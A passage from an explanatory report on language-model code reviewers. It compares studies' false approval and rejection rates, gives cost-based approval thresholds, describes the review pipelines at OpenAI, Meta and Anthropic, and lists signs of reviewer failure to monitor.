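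The researchers also compared prescribed reasoning steps with free-form reasoning. The prescribed steps barely changed the share of bugs detected in a single reviewer's unfiltered comments. It went from 34.8% to 37.0% with one way of selecting related code and from 40.0% to 39.3% with another. But after the whole process, the system found 9 bugs with the prescribed steps instead of 5 in the first case, and 9 instead of 3 in the second. The steps seem to have helped the model decide which comments to keep, rather than notice more bugs. When the model saw only the diff, the prescribed steps raised the final count from 3 bugs to 5 and the false alarm rate from 64% to 90%.

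Showing the model more relevant code helped more than either change at the first stage. A single reviewer found 23.7% of the bugs from the diff alone and 37.0% when also given the code that uses the changed variables. Many of these differences are only a few bugs, so some may be due to chance. Lu and colleagues expect prescribed steps to help less as models get better at reasoning.

### Why the false approval rates differ so much

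The table lists one or two comparisons from each study, with the figures for the two conditions in order. Pereira and Lu and their colleagues measured missed bugs instead of approvals, so their figures are only roughly comparable to the others.

| Study | Code | Contrast | False approval | False rejection | What the contrast isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud | 228 Verilog modules | Short reason after or before the verdict, GPT-4.1 | 1.8%, 10.5% | 58.8%, 33.3% | Position of the verdict |
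| Mahmud | 228 Verilog modules | One run or majority of five, GPT-5.4 | 3.5%, 3.5% | 28.9%, 29.8% | Repeated runs, with added randomness |
| Jin and Chen | 328 short Python functions | Plain or repair prompt, GPT-4o | 2.4%, 0% | 26.2%, 73.2% | Having to explain and repair after the verdict |
| Dong | 260 short Python solutions | One or eight readings, GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.3%, 70.0% | 16.0% with eight | Extra readings when any one can reject |
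| Shen and colleagues | 90 Django patches | Low or high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 45% | 6%, 6% | The effort setting |
| Yu and colleagues, security review | 534 files with security defects | Basic prompt or CWE list, GPT-4 | At most 57.9%, at most 41.1% | No correct files | The list, without showing whether it only adds strictness |
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 pull requests with a bug | One pass or Reflexion, GPT-5.2 | 73.0%, 67.2% of bugs missed | No bug-free changes | A second look and a new instruction together |
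| Lu and colleagues | About 45 C++ changes with a bug | One or three reviewers before validation, Llama 3.1 405B | 73.3%, 68.9% of bugs missed | No bug-free changes | Number of reviewers |

False approval rates in the table range from 0% to almost 90%, and most of that range probably has little to do with the methods. Claude Haiku 5.5, which appears in two of the studies, approved 3.5% of the buggy Verilog modules without running anything, but 51% to 78% of the wrong Django patches, even though it could run code there.

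The most likely reason is how the researchers chose the bugs. Every buggy Verilog module fails its design's standard test, so the set includes mistakes that ordinary testing would catch, but the wrong Django patches and Dong's wrong solutions had all passed the available tests. The amount of code also matters. The Verilog modules are at most 134 lines long and come with a full specification, whereas a Django patch may depend on code anywhere in the repository.

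Wrong labels can also change the rates a lot. Mahmud began with 120 pairs and found six in which the "buggy" module was logically correct and failed only because of how the simulator handled it. Those six accounted for 59 of the 118 false approvals. Removing them lowered Haiku's false approval rate from 8.3% to 3.5%, a bigger change than most of the prompts in these studies produced.

The studies also use different definitions of catching a bug. If a reviewer only has to reject the code, it gets credit even when its reason is wrong. Mahmud checked for this and found that 94% of the correct rejections named the real defect. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which rejected 74% of the buggy modules but explained only 41% of them correctly. The gap was much wider in the security study, where GPT-4 with the CWE list reported some defect in at least 59% of the files but found the known one in 13%.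 Jain and colleagues' panel judged only comments about code, so the table leaves it out.

Readers can reasonably compare results only within a row, where the code and the model stay the same. Ranking the rows by false approval, for example, would put GPT-4o with the repair prompt ahead of every other row, including Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, even though GPT-4o rejected almost three quarters of the correct functions.

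## Setting the approval rule and combining the methods

A reviewer's error rates don't tell a team whether to rely on it, because the two errors rarely cost the same. A mistaken rejection may waste half an hour of a developer's time, while a wrong refund formula can reach thousands of customers. Once the team has put a rough price on each error, it can calculate the expected cost per change:

cost per change = *w* × *a* × cost of a false approval + (1 − *w*) × *r* × cost of a false rejection

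As before, *w* is the share of incoming changes that are wrong, *a* is the false approval rate and *r* is the false rejection rate.

Suppose 20% of changes are wrong and the reviewer performs like Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort in the Django study, with a false approval rate of 47% and a false rejection rate of 6%. The table counts a false rejection as 1.

| Cost of a false approval | Use the reviewer | Reject everything | Approve everything |
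|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

This reviewer approves eight correct changes for every wrong one, so using it is better than rejecting everything only if a false approval does less than 8 times as much harm as a false rejection. It is worth using at 5 times, but not at 10. The break-even ratio of 8 depends heavily on the share of incoming changes that are wrong. With the same error rates, it would be 38 if 5% of changes were wrong and 2 if half were.

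In practice, "rejecting everything" usually means that a person reviews everything, so rejecting a wrong change takes time too. If every human review counts as a loss of 1 and people make no mistakes, the break-even ratio rises slightly, to 9.

The formula also helps a team choose between two versions of a reviewer. In Dong's test on short Python tasks, 20 readings caught more wrong solutions than 8 did, but also rejected more correct ones. If 20% of solutions are wrong, 20 readings are better than 8 only when a false approval is more than 4.4 times as harmful as a false rejection. Above 4.9 times, rejecting every solution is better than either. The extra readings are therefore worthwhile only in the narrow range between those ratios, even if they cost nothing to run.

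### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

If a reviewer estimates the probability *p* that a change is wrong, the team can set a threshold. Approving the change costs *p* times the cost of a false approval, on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false rejection. The team should therefore reject when

*p* ≥ cost of a false rejection / (cost of a false approval + cost of a false rejection)

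With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. If a false approval costs 10 times as much, it is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

One option is to put in the prompt how bad each kind of error is and let the model decide whether to approve the patch. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 360 issues from Python projects, each with one agent-written patch that had passed the tests and one that had failed. Four reviewers (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 and GPT-5.5) saw the issue, the patch and the nearby code, but could not run anything. They gave a failure probability and a verdict under each of two prompts. The first prompt treated both errors as equally bad, while the second treated a false approval as 10 times as bad as a false rejection and included the matching threshold.

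The costs have no bearing on whether a patch works, so the probabilities should have stayed the same, but they moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary variation. In a smaller test, repeating an identical prompt moved the probability by 5 to 15 points. Changing the costs added only 2 to 7 more, and DeepSeek's increase could be chance. Some of the probabilities were clearly not estimates of risk. In one set of 80 cases, Mistral gave the exact threshold from the prompt as its probability 37 times.

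When a false approval cost 10 times as much as a false rejection, following the models' verdicts cost between 1.37 and 3.74 per issue, while rejecting both patches would have cost 1. GPT-5.5 did worst, although it estimated risk best when the prompt did not mention costs. Kudum and colleagues then had a program apply the 9.1% threshold to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, which reduced the cost to between 1.00 and 1.13. This was still no better than rejecting every patch, and the program came close to doing that, approving at most 2.25% of them.

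The researchers also tested a design that separates estimating the risk from deciding whether to approve. The reviewer estimates the risk without seeing any costs, and a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they call the monitor, gives its own failure score. An ordinary program combines the two numbers, using weights it learned from other projects, and applies the threshold. The table shows the cost per issue when both kinds of error cost the same, so approving everything or rejecting everything would cost 1.

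| Reviewer | Reviewer alone | Monitor alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Adding the monitor cut the average cost by about 0.07, mainly because Gemini was better than three of the reviewers. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from it, and Mistral with the monitor did worse than the monitor alone.

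More elaborate combinations, including votes, medians and rules for choosing which reviewer to ask, did not reliably help either. On new projects, the combination that had done best on the practice projects gave the failing patch in a pair the higher risk score 73.5% of the time, the same as GPT-5.5 alone. This is probably because the other reviewers had little to add. They scored between 54.5% and 63.5%, and guessing would score 50%.

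When a false approval was weighted 10 times as heavily as a false rejection, every version of the program rejected every patch. Half the patches in this test fail, so reducing the risk of failure below 9.1% requires evidence that favors a working patch by more than 10 to 1, and no score was that strong. If only 20% of patches failed, a ratio above 2.5 to 1 would be enough. An approval from Opus at medium effort favors a working patch by only about 2 to 1, since Opus approves 94% of correct patches and 47% of wrong ones. The rejection of every patch is therefore partly due to the unusually high share of failing patches, and a team that receives better code might be able to approve some of it.

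The study supports asking for the risk first and applying the costs in code. However, it changed the costs and the stated threshold together, so either could have affected the models. A single prompt that asks for the risk before mentioning costs might work just as well.

### Why OpenAI's reviewer reports less

A reviewer that posts comments and leaves the decision to a person can have different priorities from one that blocks changes. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI accepted a modest drop in the share of real problems its reviewer finds in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. They want the reviewer to report findings that maximize

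P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that fixing a bug before the merge saves 30 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth posting if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. If fixing the bug early would save 10 hours, the minimum drops to about 2.5%. The formula therefore filters out more of the doubtful comments about small problems than about serious ones. It covers one comment at a time, so the team has to count any loss of trust from repeated false alarms as extra time wasted per false alarm.

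This priority makes sense as long as a person still reads the change. If developers start merging anything that gets no comments, each missed bug becomes a false approval. Trębacz and colleagues call such over-reliance a serious risk.

OpenAI keeps the reviewer that people use separate from the automatic checks it uses to train coding models. The training checks are designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less. They can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to work out what the developer meant. A team that copies a strict training check into its review process is likely to get many unwanted comments.

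By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. These figures suggest that developers find the comments useful, but the false approval rate is unknown because nobody checked the pull requests that received no comments. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes need bug fixes later, but they don't say how many fewer.

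Their evidence for giving a reviewer tools is more useful to other teams. People rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the diff. Because both results got better, the tools seem to have improved the model's judgment instead of making it stricter. The post charts the results without giving figures in the text, and it doesn't separate the benefit of reading the repository from the benefit of running code.

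### Testing the reviewer's own fix

Running code can also catch a reviewer's mistaken rejections. Jin and Chen built a filter for reviewers that propose a fix whenever they reject something. It runs the original code and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement, then decides as follows:

| Original code | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and gives the same outputs | Approve the original |
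| Passes | Fails | Approve the original |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Review again up to twice, then keep the rejection if nothing is resolved |

The filter reduced the average false rejection rate across five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False approvals usually rose slightly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, they rose from 1.9% to 3.1%, while false rejections fell from 46.0% to 8.7%. If 20% of changes were wrong and these rates held, the filter would save money unless a false approval cost more than about 124 times as much as a false rejection.

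Part of this gain only offsets errors that the prompt caused. The filter needs a proposed fix, and asking for one made the models reject much more correct code. With the filter, GPT-4o rejected 23.2% of correct HumanEval functions, slightly fewer than the 26.2% it rejected with the plain prompt and no filter. On MBPP, it rejected more with the filter (40.0%) than with the plain prompt alone (35.9%).

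A bigger problem is that the filter depends on the quality of its tests. In this experiment, it could run the benchmark's own tests, which the reviewer never saw. A reviewer is most useful for bugs that the available tests miss, and for those bugs the filter may overturn a correct rejection. Suppose a reviewer rejects the refund function that always divides by 365 and fixes it correctly. If no test covers a policy that includes 29 February, both versions pass with the same outputs, so the filter approves the buggy original.

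A bad fix can also lead the filter to approve buggy code. Suppose the reviewer correctly rejects the 365-day version, but its fix divides by 366 whenever the policy starts in a leap year. If the tests include a policy starting on 1 July 2028, which lasts 365 days, the original passes and the fix fails, so the filter approves the original. Using the filter's result to trigger a second review is safer, especially when a false approval would have serious consequences.

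### Two pipelines in use

Meta lets a combined system approve some changes without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe its main steps for changes written by AI tools:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and tools that Meta has not approved. A tool that works from a preset prompt also needs a clean record over the past 60 days, including no production incidents.
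2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Only changes below a set risk level continue, and each organization within Meta can set its own level.
3. A language model reads the code. It has to place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person.
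4. An approved change waits before merging, so that a person can still reject it.

The third step resembles a strict checklist. Like the design Kudum and colleagues recommend, the system keeps much of the cost decision outside the language model, in the second step's risk limits.

The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Developers later reverted the merged changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the merged changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Meta chose these changes because they were low-risk, so they should have caused fewer problems under any reviewer, which weakens the figures as evidence for automatic review. Meta also relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues don't give separate incident rates for the two limits, so the effect of relaxing it on safety is unclear.

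According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, several agents examine a pull request at the same time, each looking for a different class of issue. A further step checks the possible bugs against the code's actual behavior to remove false alarms. The tool then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments. It leaves approval to people and never blocks a change itself, but a team can have its own program read the number of important findings and block the merge if there are any.

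Teams can write their own rules in a `REVIEW.md` file, which every agent receives. The file can hold checklist items such as "New API routes have an integration test", or require a file and line number for any claim about what the code does. Anthropic advises keeping it short because a long file weakens the most important rules.

A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, well over 100 times the price of an Opus review in the Django study. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that after the company introduced the tool, the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but the true share could be higher because they may ignore a bad comment without marking it. Neither document gives the number of bugs the tool misses.

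### An order for the steps

A team that wants to combine the methods could use them in this order:

1. Run all the existing tests, along with any automatic rules for known faults. This step has the best evidence, since running the rest of the developers' tests caught more bad patches on SWE-bench without using a model at all.
2. Ask a few specific checklist questions about past defects, and require a quoted line and a failing input for each reported problem. The evidence is promising but weak, because whoever wrote the pointed questions in Vagabond Research's test already knew the bugs.
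3. Have the reviewer examine the change with access to the repository and the ability to run code, and give its verdict last. OpenAI's evaluation supports using tools, and Mahmud's hardware study supports putting the verdict last, mainly as a way to reduce false rejections.
4. If the second and third steps disagree, send the change to a different model or a person. In Mahmud's study, disagreement between two strong models was a useful sign of which modules to check.

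Kudum and colleagues provide some further support for the last step. When GPT-5.5 gave both patches for an issue the same risk score, they asked it to compare the two directly. This raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 76.0% and required an extra call for only 9% of issues. Comparing every pair directly gave an accuracy of 73.0%. But choosing the better of two patches is easier than deciding whether a single patch is correct.

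No study has tested the whole sequence, so the order is a matter of judgment. The checks that use the fewest resources come first, so that a model doesn't have to review changes that fail a test. If both steps miss a bug, there is no disagreement to send to someone else, so a person should still read some of the changes that both approve.

The cost formula can help decide when a person should review a change. Suppose a human review costs *h* and the person is always right. Asking a person is cheaper than approving when *p* times the cost of a false approval exceeds *h*, and cheaper than rejecting when (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false rejection exceeds *h*. If a false approval costs 10, a false rejection costs 1 and a human review costs 0.25, a person should review every change whose risk *p* is between 2.5% and 75%. Human review is therefore an alternative to rejecting everything when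 false approvals are costly.

The reviewer's approval may still not be enough. If 20% of all changes were wrong, 11% of the changes that Opus approves at medium effort would be wrong, well above the 2.5% limit. A person would have to look at every approved change unless other evidence, such as a very simple diff, lowered the risk.

### Signs of failure in use

A reviewer that did well on a test set can do worse on real changes, particularly after a new model version or a change in the kind of code it receives. False approvals are hard to notice because nothing signals them, so the team has to look for them.

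| Sign of failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The reviewer approves bugs that the team planted | Regularly review copies of recent changes with known bugs, on a branch that cannot merge |
| All the votes approve code that later proves wrong | Look up the votes for every bug that reaches users, and have a person read a random sample of unanimous approvals |
| Checklist answers have no evidence | Have a program confirm that the quoted line exists and that the given input produces the stated result |
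| The reviewer approves changes without any reasoning | Record reasoning tokens, tool calls and test runs, and repeat any review that has almost none |
| The comments describe a bug but the verdict is "approve" | Have another model read only the comments and flag possible defects |
| The review fails or returns no usable verdict | Count it as "not reviewed" and run it again |

The planted bugs should resemble bugs that have escaped review, not simple mutants. A small monthly sample won't reveal modest changes in the false approval rate. With 40 planted bugs and a measured rate of 47%, the uncertainty is about 16 percentage points either way, so the team should combine several months of results.

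Unanimous votes need checking because models share blind spots, as those on Kohli's panel did. If a person reads 100 unanimous approvals and finds no bugs, as many as 3% of all unanimous approvals could still be wrong.

Asking for evidence is realistic with current models. In the Django study, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch gave a concrete input and its output, or a command and its result. Approvals are harder to check this way because no single input proves that code is correct. The team can at least require the reviewer to list the inputs it tried.

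The amount of reasoning is easy to monitor. Shen and colleagues found that 28 of 810 reviews used no reasoning tokens, and all 28 approved the patch. These reviews all came from Opus or Sonnet, and none were at high effort. Some of the approvals were right, so a lack of reasoning tokens is a reason to repeat the review rather than reject the change.

Comments that contradict the verdict could reveal many more false approvals. Of the 290 reviews that approved a wrong Django patch, 163 raised a specific concern about how the code worked. Sending every approval that raised such a concern to a person would have flagged more than half of the false approvals. Shen and colleagues did not count how often approvals of correct patches raise similar concerns, so a team should measure that before adopting the rule.

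Failed reviews can also let changes through unnoticed. In the Django study, Sonnet returned an unusable verdict in 10 of its 270 reviews and Haiku in 5. When Anthropic's Code Review hits an error or runs out of time, it posts no findings and does not block the merge. A program that blocks merges only when the review reports an important bug could treat this as a clean review, so it should first confirm that the review finished.
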